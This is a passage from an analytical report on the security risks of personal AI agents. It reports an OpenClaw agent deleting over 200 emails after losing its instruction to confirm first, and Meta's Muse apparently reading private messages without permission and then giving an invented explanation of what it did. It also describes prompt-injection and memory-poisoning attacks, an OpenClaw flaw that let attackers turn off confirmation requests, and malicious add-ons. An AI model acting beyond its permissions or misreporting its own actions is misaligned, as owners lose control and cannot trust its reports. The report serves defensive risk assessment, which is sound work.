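Approval on a separate device also works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. Instinct's agent can read verification codes, so a code sent by text or email may not prove that the owner approved anything. A prompt in the bank's own app on the owner's phone would be better, if the agent doesn't control the phone. Wells Fargo's new agreement covers approvals of this kind. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant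 said that checking identity only at login holds banks back. An agent that has the password passes that check once and can then do anything the owner could.

A bank could reserve such prompts for new payees, unusual sums and changes to recovery details, so that they stay rare enough for people to read them.

The brokerage Robinhood combines several of these limits. According to XOOMAR, a technology blog that cites American Banker, Robinhood's accounts for agents keep money separate from the customer's other funds and have hard spending limits and a one-tap shut-off. A customer who puts $500 in such an account can lose that $500 but not the rest of their savings. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer still bears all the risk of the agent's orders.

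### An agent that can do less

The obvious objection is that people want agents because they finish tasks. An agent that can't send, pay or delete leaves its owner with drafts and unpaid bills, and someone who has to complete every task may decide that the agent isn't worth having. Restrictions can also cost money. A household with $10,000 in a checking account at 0.1 per cent interest earns $10 a year, but would earn $400 if an agent moved the money to an account paying 4 per cent.

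Joe Sullivan, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, accepts that the access that makes agents useful also endangers their users. In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), he advises users to "start narrow" and give an agent more access as it earns trust. Sullivan had an agent book a rental car without giving it access to his Avis account. That works for a single booking, but tidying an inbox requires access to the whole inbox.

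An agent's good record is also weak evidence about correlated failure. A year of good behavior shows that the agent rarely makes mistakes on ordinary days, but it shows very little about whether the agent is vulnerable to a once-in-a-century attack that works on every copy. If owners grant more access after each month without problems, most of them may have granted nearly everything by the time such an attack comes.

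Most of what people want from an agent doesn't require the dangerous powers. Finding the right flight, comparing prices and filling in the passenger details take an hour, while approving the payment takes a few seconds. Few people need an agent to change their recovery address, so they would lose almost nothing if it couldn't. Payments to new recipients are also uncommon for most households. Withholding the power to send email would be a much greater loss, because a person may want dozens of replies a day, although each one is irreversible. Letting the agent reply only to people the owner already writes to would keep much of the benefit, but it could still send them something private or embarrassing.

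A strict rule can also backfire. Customers gave agents their bank passwords even though the banks' terms forbade it, presumably because that was easiest. If a bank offers no limited access, or makes it tedious to set up, some customers will keep handing over their passwords, which gives the agent every power the bank wanted to withhold.

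## How far one failure travels through a person's accounts

Long before personal agents existed, a person could lose most of their accounts through one failure, because most websites let people reset a forgotten password by email. *Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) examined how 239 of the world's busiest websites let users recover their accounts. On 81.1 per cent of them, someone who could read a user's email needed nothing else to take over the account. So if an agent can already read a person's email, also giving it access to those accounts may add little to how far one failure can spread.

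Financial sites were the exception, as none of the six in the study accepted email alone and five required at least two kinds of proof. That sample is small, and it excludes most banks because only their own customers could register. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, found that only about 18 per cent of sites had updated their recovery rules over two years. Many have probably tightened them since.

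An agent therefore matters most for the accounts that email couldn't already open, such as the bank account.

### Account access graphs

*User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann, Radomirovic and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to map these connections. Every account, device and password is a point on the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means the first helps open the second. Each colour of arrow leading to a point marks a separate way to open it, which requires everything those arrows come from. Unlocking a phone, for example, requires the handset and either a fingerprint or a PIN.

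*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) describes how to score such a graph. An account that requires several things gets the rating of the hardest one to obtain, and an account with alternative routes gets the rating of the easiest, so a long password doesn't raise an account's rating if a text message can reset it.

Connecting an agent to an account adds a route into it and usually removes none. Under this scoring, the agent can't make the account safer, and it weakens the account only if the agent is easier to take over than the weakest existing route. The agent may make no difference to a shopping account that can be reset by email, but it may greatly weaken a bank account that requires two proofs of identity.

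Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, mapped how the accounts and devices of 20 people, mostly young adults, gave access to one another. For 14 of them, the one that gave access to the most others was a device, usually a phone or computer that stayed logged in, rather than an email account. An agent that runs on its owner's computer, as OpenClaw does, is therefore often running on the device that gives the most access. Seven of the 20 also had loops, such as two mailboxes that could each be used to reset the other's password. Participants in *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (2021) had such loops too, and often learned how their accounts were connected only during the study.

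Connections between accounts help owners as well as thieves. In *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, Radomirović (2025) points out that missing connections have locked people out of important accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the 20 people couldn't use either of their mailboxes for 30 days because they had lost a foreign phone number. An agent that was still logged in might have prevented this.

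### The attack on Mat Honan

On 3 August 2012 attackers took over the accounts of Mat Honan, a technology journalist, in less than an hour. They moved from Amazon to Apple, then to Gmail and then to Twitter. They wanted only his Twitter account, because they liked its three-letter username. Honan (2012) reports in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* that they deleted his Google account and erased his phone, tablet and laptop to stop him from getting back in.

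Amazon displayed a detail about Honan that it considered harmless, and Apple accepted the same detail as proof of identity. Neither company would have found much wrong by checking its own rules, but an access graph covering both would have shown the connection. Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues later extended the method in *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* to show how access changes as an attacker adds and removes ways in, as happened to Honan that afternoon.

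Honan wrote that the attackers could have used his email to get into his online banking, but they didn't try. His case shows that attackers can take over accounts at four companies together even when no agent runs them. It doesn't show that they would have reached his money too, and the 2018 study gives some reason to think a bank might have kept them out.

He recovered his Google account within days. In a radio interview carried by APR (2012), he said he was still missing a year and a half of photographs of his daughter. By then, Apple and Amazon appeared to be changing their procedures, according to Silicon Republic's *Amazon and Apple make security changes following hack attack on Wired reporter* (2012).

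### What an agent adds

Honan's attackers had to get through three more companies after Amazon, and any of them could have stopped the attack. If each had stopped half the attempts, only one attack in eight would have got through all three. An attacker has to succeed only once against an agent that holds the logins for all four accounts.

The steps also gave Honan some warning. Taking over his Apple and Google accounts triggered emails, although the attackers moved at least one of them to the trash, and he noticed the attack when his phone switched itself off. A hijacked agent doesn't need to reset any passwords, so it triggers no such emails. Some websites in the 2018 study blocked logins that looked abnormal, but an agent's login uses the right password and may come from the usual place. If a bank can't tell an agent from its customer, it has even less chance of detecting that the agent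 has been hijacked.

An agent also works faster than a person. The attackers reset the Twitter password 29 minutes after calling Apple. An agent already logged in to all the owner's accounts could presumably do comparable damage in a minute or two, before the owner has looked at a phone.

Apps with end-to-end encryption keep private messages unreadable to everyone except the sender and recipient, but an agent can be given access to them. Walsh, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), objected that a ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages leaves the encryption intact but reads the texts once they are legible on the user's Mac. Someone who takes over an agent with such access also gets private conversations that breaking into the person's email in 2018 would usually not have exposed.

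### Counting what falls

A small graph can show how much these additions matter. Suppose a person has email, a bank account, text messages and a file store, connected as follows:

- Messages → email, because a text can reset the email password.
- Email → files, because an email can reset the file store's password.
- Email and messages together → bank, because the bank asks for both.

A more careful person protects the email with a security key instead, which removes the arrow from messages to email. Now give either person an agent:

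- Agent → email, bank, messages and files, because it holds the logins to all four.
- Email, messages or files → agent, if it obeys instructions that an attacker has placed there.

The table counts how many of the four accounts the attacker ends up with.

| Where the attacker starts | Ordinary person, no agent | Careful person, no agent | Either person, with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2 | 2 | 4 |
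| Bank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Messages | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Files | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The agent itself | No agent | No agent | 4 |

Even without the agent, the ordinary person could lose all four accounts through their text messages. The agent raises their average loss, taken across the four accounts where a failure could start, from 2 accounts to 3.25. The careful person's average loss rises from 1.25 to the same 3.25, so their precautions no longer reduce it.

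The last column assumes that planted instructions always work. If they work 1 time in 35, roughly the rate for indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol, an attacker who starts in the careful person's files gets about 1.1 accounts on average instead of 4. But the attacker can try again, and 35 independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Good filters also don't help in the bottom row, because there the attacker has already taken over the agent or stolen its logins.

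Limiting the agent to read-only access to the bank would not protect the bank account in this example. The agent could still read both email and texts, which together are enough to reset the bank password. If the agent couldn't read texts, an attacker who took it over would get only the email and files, and would still need the texts to reset the password.

Li, Wang and Sun proposed that email providers require an extra check, such as a code sent to the phone, before anyone could open a password-reset message. This would help whether or not the person uses an agent. In the graph, access to email alone would no longer be enough to open the files. However, an agent that could also read the code would get past the check.

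### Tests of six OpenClaw-type agents

These counts also hold only if a hijacked agent would carry an attack from one account to the next. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this, using 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five related Chinese products. The cases fell into 13 categories that follow the usual course of a break-in, from gathering information and stealing logins to spreading to other machines, sending out data and disrupting a business.

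| Agent and model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Mini | Gathering information 71.4%; sending out data 0% |
| OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | Stealing logins 28.57%; sending out data 20%; spreading to other machines 8.33% |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot) with Kimi K2.5 | Spreading to other machines 66.67% |
| QClaw (Tencent) with Claude Sonnet 4 | Stealing logins 85.71%; sending out data 80% |
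| AutoClaw (Zhipu) with GLM-4.6V | Gaining higher privileges 70%; bringing in outside tools for an attack 71.43% |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | Running harmful commands 58.33%; evading defences 35.71% |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | Gathering information 50% |

Attempts to gather information succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time on average, partly because routine maintenance uses the same commands. Later stages of an attack succeeded less often but became easier once the attacker had that information.

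In the two rows with Kimi K2.5, the model was the same, but attacks spread to other machines eight times as often in KimiClaw as in OpenClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the KimiClaw framework, which gives the model more tools and carries on through more steps. How far a failure spreads therefore depends on the choices of whoever builds the framework as well as on how safe the model is.

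Some of the other differences may be luck, because the percentages are consistent with very few tests in each category. For example, 85.71 per cent is 6 out of 7, and 20 per cent is 1 out of 5. The gap between OpenClaw's two models in sending out data could be due to a single test. The gap between KimiClaw and OpenClaw, which fits 8 out of 12 against 1 out of 12, is harder to attribute to luck.

The categories come from break-ins at companies, where "spreading" means moving from one computer to another. Moving from someone's email to their bank is a different task, and it may be easier for an agent that already has both logins. The tests also don't show how often a stranger would gain control of an agent.

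### False memories

Changing every password usually ends an ordinary break-in, but it doesn't remove false information from an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which an agent reads a web page that falsely names a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings, and stores this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the agent recommends the company in response to a request that doesn't look suspicious.

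The same thing could happen with the plumber's invoice. An agent that once stored a forger's account number as the plumber's might pay the next genuine bill to the forger, even if the owner had already deleted the fake invoice. A list of known payees would stop this only if the bank or some other software kept it separately from the agent's memory.

The best-known research attack of this kind, MINJA, planted its false records more than 95 per cent of the time and changed what the agent later did more than 70 per cent of the time. It worked on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all old models by late 2026. According to a paper from January 2026, the test conditions were idealised. The attackers also typed their own requests to the agent, whereas a stranger can usually reach a personal agent only through something it reads. The rates for personal agents are therefore probably lower,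 although TechRadar reports that memory poisoning has worked in demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Forcepoint suggests that agents store the source of each memory and whether the user confirmed it, and treat payment details with extra suspicion. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the agent would hold the new one until the user decides. This would catch a second account number for a plumber whose number the agent had already stored. It might miss a false number that arrived before the real one, unless the extra suspicion made the agent ask the user.

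### Errors in 2026

Summer Yue lost email through an error in February 2026, and she reported damage to one account. According to TechBriefly (2026), the OpenClaw agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox before it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. Reports of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an agent that "tried" to delete them.

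Yue suspected that the main inbox was too big. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills the model's context window, the framework compresses the earlier text. The compression presumably removed her instruction to confirm before acting. If the agent had also run her bank account, that instruction might have been the only thing protecting it too. An error can therefore spread across accounts without an attacker, because the same lost instruction may have protected all of them.

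The Muse case is harder to classify. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reported on 23 September 2026 that Muse had suggested, unprompted, that Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, turn a private conversation with his podcast co-host into a column. The suggestion also mentioned a message from his editor. Aten said he had never let Muse read his messages.

Meta replied that Muse can read messages on a Mac only if the user turns on both a messages connector and a permission called Full Disk Access. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off, according to 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026). *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a developer's attempt to reproduce the problem. The developer's program couldn't read the messages without that permission, and going through another app set off a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece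 believed Meta on the technical point but couldn't say what had gone wrong. Muse had first explained that it read Aten's notifications. Reece concluded that it had invented this explanation, so asking an agent what it did isn't a reliable way to find out.

In November, Reuters saw posts by Meta employees with similar complaints. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Meta answered that Android users have to opt in to this and that its employees test different versions from the public's. People can easily overlook notifications as a connection because a single permission can expose a little of every app on the phone, sometimes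 including verification codes.

When another employee asked about fishing weather, Muse reported two bank balances, to the cent. A member of Meta's superintelligence team attributed such messages to hallucination, meaning the model had made them up. Even if a balance is invented and nothing has leaked, the owner still has to check. According to *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026), Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents.

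| Case | Error or attack | What it reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honan, August 2012 | Attack, with no agent involved | Amazon, Apple, Google and Twitter accounts and three devices | Google account recovered; photographs still missing days later |
| Yue, February 2026 | Error | One mailbox | More than 200 emails deleted before she stopped the agent |
| Aten, September 2026 | Alleged error | Private messages | Meta denies it; cause unknown |
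| Meta employees, reported November 2026 | Errors, partly disputed | Apparently a Signal notification; the bank balances were invented | Meta called them isolated |

Honan's case is the only one of the four in which a single compromise is known to have reached several kinds of account, and it didn't involve an agent. Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were exposed, which means outsiders could have reached everything some agents held, but the exposure isn't evidence that anyone did.

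### Measuring the added risk

The most useful figure would be the number of accounts a person loses per break-in, with and without an agent. When customers report fraud, each bank or email provider sees only its own accounts, so it would have to ask every victim which other accounts were lost, in what order, and whether an agent had access to them. The comparison should also match people by how many accounts they have and how they recover access, because early users of agents probably have more accounts than most people and may be more careful.

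The study wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 20 per cent of break-ins reach a second kind of account when the victim has no agent, and 40 per cent when the victim does. About 80 victims in each group would be enough to detect that difference four times out of five. If 1 per cent of people suffer a break-in each year, the study would need to follow about 8,000 people in each group for a year, and Muse alone has more than a thousand times that many users.

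Researchers could get a quicker answer by simulating people with email, a bank account, messages and files, applying the recovery rules that real companies have in 2026, and starting an attack at each account in turn. The table assumes that planted instructions always work. Running every attack with and without an agent would replace that assumption with a measured rate. The simulation would also need a survey of how banks now let customers back into their accounts, since the 2018 study covered only six financial sites.

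## How many people fail together

Security firms found tens of thousands of OpenClaw agents open to the internet in early 2026, but nobody has published how many owners lost anything. OpenClaw is still the best-documented case of a fault that many people's agents share, because owners run their own copies, which outsiders can find by scanning the internet. Muse and Dots run on their makers' servers, so outsiders can't count them.

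### Eleven days in early 2026

OpenClaw became popular in the last week of January, and several of its best-known security problems became known almost immediately. The dates come mainly from *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that tracks attacks on AI systems.

- 25 January: O'Reilly reports hundreds of open control pages.
- 26 January: researchers show that a poisoned add-on can take over the computer of someone who installs it.
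- 29 January: OpenClaw's developers release version 2026.1.29, which repairs a takeover flaw known as CVE-2026-25253.
- 31 January: 21,639 copies are open to the internet, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.
- 1 February: the flaw's official record appears, as GCVE (2026) shows.
- 3 February: researchers show that a malicious web page can leave lasting instructions in an agent.
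- 4 February: Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) describes an audit that found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub.

The security firm DepthFirst discovered the takeover flaw, which let a stranger seize an agent if its owner visited a malicious website, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant*. The stranger could then use whatever the agent could reach. According to MITRE, they could also turn off the agent's requests for confirmation and run commands on the owner's computer. The fix came out three days before the official record of the flaw, so owners who updated at once did so before anyone could learn of the flaw from that record.

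The malicious add-ons were a separate problem, and updating OpenClaw didn't remove them. Some posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and infected their users' computers (Fortune, 2026). According to Cyera, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 add-ons then in the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. These add-ons could steal passwords, browser data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. By 1 March there were 1,184 malicious add-ons among more than 10,700, according to Admin By Request, a security company. Their number had more than tripled, though their share of the registry had fallen slightly, from 12 to 11 per cent.

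An add-on's popularity didn't mean it was safe. *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Cisco tested an add-on that someone had pushed to the top of the registry and found that it silently sent users' data to an outside server. A bad add-on near the top can reach many people, because the most popular tenth of add-ons received 46.93 per cent of all downloads, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). But download counts don't show how many people an add-on reaches. In the demonstration of 26 January, researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry and reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

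### Why the counts disagree

Counts of exposed OpenClaw copies range from 17,500 to about half a million. Some of the difference is due to growth, but much of it is due to firms searching in different ways.

The security firm Hunt.io searched for the titles of control pages (*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 2026). Cyera used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how Cruz, at the security firm Bitsight, scanned OpenClaw's default port, the numbered channel on which it normally listens, every day for nearly two weeks. *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the result of SecurityScorecard's first day of scanning, and *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives the company's total from a few days later. In March,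 a researcher at Cato Networks ran a live search during an interview with VentureBeat. The security blog CyberDesserts ran another a week later (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed copies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages under OpenClaw's two earlier names |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,500 | Control pages under all three names |
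| 4 February | Cyera | 24,478 | Servers listed by Shodan, most of them not online |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Every copy seen on at least one day |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000 | First 24 hours of scanning |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's running total |
| 24 March | VentureBeat | About 500,000 | A live search with unpublished terms |
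| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Copies that had just answered on four ports |

The two March figures both came from Censys data, yet one is eight times the other. CyberDesserts published its search terms and counted only copies that had answered a scan since the previous day. A looser search could also pick up old records or count one machine several times, so the half-million figure is probably much too high.

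Exposure may not have fallen between February and March, although CyberDesserts concluded that it had dropped by about 53 per cent. Almost all of the 63,070 copies CyberDesserts counted were on the default port, where Hunt.io had found only 47.3 per cent of copies. If that share still applied in March, about 133,000 copies were exposed in total, nearly the same as in February.

These figures all count copies, not people. One owner can run several copies, and many of the copies were experiments that may never have had access to anyone's email or bank login. The counts also leave out any copy that its owner set up correctly.

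### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

An agent is exposed if strangers can reach its control page, vulnerable if it has a flaw they could use, and compromised if someone has used such a flaw. News reports often confused the three. Çelebi (2026) wrote that hackers had compromised more than 28,000 systems, but SecurityScorecard's count of 28,663 was of internet addresses with exposed control pages.

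Censys found that most exposed control pages required a password or token, although Cruz points out that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password. According to GitLab, the takeover flaw affected every version before 2026.1.29, even on computers that accepted no outside connections. Internet scans can't find agents on those computers, so the number of vulnerable agents may have been far higher than any published figure.

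On 9 February, SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of the 40,214 OpenClaw copies that scans found, or 32 per cent, were open to takeover. Its article later put the share at 35.4 per cent, while Çelebi and others reported 63 per cent. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a critique in an OpenClaw user guide, reports these figures but could not verify the 63 per cent.

The evidence of break-ins is much thinner. SecurityScorecard at first linked 549 copies of OpenClaw to earlier breaches, about 1 per cent of those it had found. By the time its total passed 135,000, it had linked about 53,300, or 39 per cent. Strobes, a security company, explains that these copies ran on infrastructure that had appeared in breach data. Most copies ran on rented servers, whose addresses pass from one customer to the next, so the breach may have affected an earlier customer. A jump from 1 to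 39 per cent within days looks more like a change in how SecurityScorecard matched copies to breaches than a wave of break-ins.

VentureBeat reports that on 22 February someone offered to sell access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000, with the executive's OpenClaw agent as the main selling point. Access to this one agent exposed the company as well as the executive, because the buyer would get every conversation with the agent, the company's database, keys to a share-trading account, and what the executive had told the agent about family and finances. OpenClaw had stored all of this unencrypted.

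Evidence from decoy computers is mixed on how hard attackers were trying. Cruz quotes an operator whose decoy received its first probes within minutes, some from people who had evidently studied OpenClaw's code. In *Scanning for AI Models*, Bruneau (2026) of the SANS Internet Storm Center traced a month of probes for OpenClaw and other AI software to what seemed to be a single source. One decoy logged only six events on 15 June, all generic, according to *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026).

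### What the affected agents shared

The remedy for a failure depends on which layer people shared, and OpenClaw's first year includes a case at each one.

| Shared layer | Example | Who was at risk | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | CVE-2026-25253 | Everyone with a version before 2026.1.29 | Researchers demonstrated it |
| Default settings | A packaged version that accepts connections from the network | Owners who installed that version and kept its settings | Open control pages |
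| Add-ons | The campaign behind 335 malicious add-ons | Anyone who installed one | Real malware, but no count of victims |
| Provider | A badly secured database at Moltbook, a social network for agents | Owners whose agents had joined | Researchers could read the data |

OpenClaw's default settings complicate Birman and Schneider's case for a single expert setup. They treated configuration mistakes as separate errors, but thousands of OpenClaw owners made the same one. The standard installation accepts connections only from the owner's own computer, but the version packaged for Docker, a common way to run programs in isolated containers, accepts them from the network. Cruz also found that many owners turned off a protection so they could reach their agents from anywhere. Strobes suspects that people were copying the same insecure templates. A single expert setup would have prevented many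 of these mistakes, but they had spread because owners shared a bad setup.

Even NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which is meant to make OpenClaw safer by running its agents under tighter restrictions, had such a fault. In August, *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) reported that one of NemoClaw's network settings let malicious websites plant lasting instructions in those agents.

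Moltbook's database exposed 1.5 million access tokens but only 35,000 email addresses. With about 43 tokens per address, the number of people affected was probably far smaller than 1.5 million. One company's mistake exposed all of them, however carefully they had set up their own agents.

Prompt injection gets most of the attention but accounts for a minority of reported problems. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted 521 weaknesses described in Reddit posts and OpenClaw's bug reports. Faulty access control made up 35.3 per cent, exposure 18.4 per cent and injection of all kinds 16.7 per cent. Prompt injection may be undercounted, though, because a successful attack may leave no sign for people to report.

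### How quickly owners installed the fix

One argument for a single well-guarded product is that its provider can repair every copy at once. OpenClaw owners had to update their own copies, and VentureBeat reported in March that there was still no central way to patch them or shut them down.

OpenClaw's name changes give a rough measure of how fast owners updated. The software was called Clawdbot until 27 January, Moltbot for the next three days and OpenClaw from 30 January, and its control page shows the name in use when the owner installed or last updated the software. On 3 February, five days after the repair, 8.8 per cent of the copies Hunt.io found had the name OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard put the figure at 22 per cent on 9 February.

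The number of copies with older names also rose between the two counts, from about 16,000 to 31,000. Some of the increase must come from the firms' different search methods. Cruz found that the number also rose because people were still installing the Moltbot version after OpenClaw had replaced it. The share with the newest name could therefore have grown through new installations alone, even if no owner updated an old copy.

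Research on a similar program suggests this is possible. Ollama lets people run language models on their own computers, and *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) followed exposed copies that lacked one of five security fixes. Between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of them were updated in place during the study, while 30 to 65 per cent disappeared. Up to 1,796 new copies then appeared already out of date. Some of the missing copies may have been updated and moved to a new address, but the risk seems to have fallen mostly because people stopped running the software.

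Even a conscientious owner would have found it hard to keep up with OpenClaw. Its developers had published 602 security advisories by 15 May, or nearly six a day since the end of January, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). In 2003, Microsoft released one patch every six days, and most users couldn't keep up. OpenClaw's advisories came in waves as more researchers began looking for flaws. In the second half of February, 150 arrived while developers were still repairing flaws from the first 73, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The total therefore reflects how hard people were looking as well as how many flaws there were.

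The software improved for those who updated it. An outside audit reported in September found 24 flaws, none critical, and the developers fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). But the defaults remained a problem. Version 2.0, released in August, included a sandbox for untrusted code that was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

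The evidence on update speed favours a provider that updates everyone. Owners who ran their own copies were slow to replace old versions, and the variety among those versions didn't protect them because they all had the takeover flaw.

### The CrowdStrike update

A provider that can repair every copy of an agent in minutes can also spread a fault to all of them just as quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion and expected insurance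 to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of that.

The common cause was the update system that normally protected these customers by sending them defences against new threats. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages.

A faulty update to a personal agent would probably be easier to repair than the Windows crash, because Meta runs Muse on its own servers, whereas technicians had to visit many of the crashed machines. But a faulty agent may keep acting, which a crashed computer can't do. Suppose an update made Muse delete emails it was supposed to file, and Meta withdrew it after 78 minutes. About 2.5 million people use Muse daily. If each gives it one such task a day, at a random time, about 135,000 people would lose email before the withdrawal, and restoring the old version of Muse wouldn't bring the messages back.

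### When the provider stops

OpenAI's services failed for many users for much of 10 June 2025, after a routine update disconnected a large number of its servers from the network. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. The two come from competing companies and use different models, but someone using one as a backup for the other could have lost both that day.

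An outage of a few hours would only delay most of what a personal agent does. It is worst halfway through a task, such as after the agent has cancelled one hotel and before it has booked another. The owner may not know which steps the agent had finished, especially if the log is on the provider's servers.

A government can also take a model out of use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October. Most of a household's monthly bills could fall due in those 19 days. Someone whose OpenClaw agent used one of the two models could have switched it to another, perhaps within minutes, but owners of products with no choice of model would have had to wait for the provider. Switching is risky because attacks that fail on one model may succeed on another, and the owner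 would have had no time to test the replacement. Many owners would have switched in the same few days, and if most chose the same model, they would have formed a new monoculture.

When a company goes bankrupt, its users' data may go to a buyer. Character.AI, whose chatbots are companions and don't run anyone's accounts, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the company's platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

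If the maker of a personal agent went bankrupt, it might hold tokens for its customers' email and bank accounts and a memory of what the agent had read there, as well as their conversations. Customers can cancel the tokens at the bank or email provider, but this doesn't erase the agent's memory. Whoever bought the company would get the agent memories of every customer on the same day, without breaking into any system.

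### How insurers classify shared risk

Insurers call the danger of many claims at once accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources of this risk into three classes. The paper uses "correlation" more narrowly than this report uses "correlated failure", which covers all three. Many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from a market for AI insurance.

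| Class | Meaning | Example | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Many customers depend on one supplier | An outage at a model provider | A backup with a different provider; several kinds of model at one provider |
| Correlation | One outside event raises losses for customers who are otherwise separate | An attack that works on every company's models; a court ruling that widens liability | Rapid repair, in the case of attacks |
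| Systemic | Agents cause harm by reacting to one another | A feedback loop like those behind flash crashes in stock markets | Tests with many agents; automatic brakes on traffic between them |

Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the underlying computing. The cloud companies have a good record of staying online, but Trout and colleagues don't think the model providers do yet.

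Some consider rapid repair an underrated benefit of a fast-moving technology. If developers rebuild much of the software every few months, a hidden flaw has less time to do damage. OpenClaw's record only partly supports this, because its developers released repairs quickly but many owners didn't install them.

Backups are also more complicated for a person than for a company. According to Trout and colleagues, most developers who build on these models keep a second provider ready. An OpenClaw owner could do the same by choosing a spare model, and the agent would still have only one set of logins. A Muse user would instead need a second agent with its own access to the same accounts. The second agent would guard against an outage, but if each agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, having two would nearly double the chance that a thief gets in. The user could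 avoid most of the added risk by setting up the second agent in advance and connecting it to the accounts only when the first one fails.

Insurers exclude large outages at model providers and cap their policies at tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call both measures blunt but effective. They want insurers to find out how many agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools, which nobody tracks systematically. They also want insurers to estimate losses for specific disasters, as they already do for hurricanes.

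### Losses that nobody has measured

CrowdStrike's failure came with estimates of the number of machines affected and the money lost within two weeks. OpenClaw has neither. The count of exposed copies is uncertain by a factor of two or more, nobody knows how many people installed a malicious add-on, and the one takeover described in detail has an asking price but no measured loss. OpenClaw's record therefore can't supply the numbers for Nagaraj and Lee's common-shock formula, which needs the chance of a shared shock and the loss to each person.

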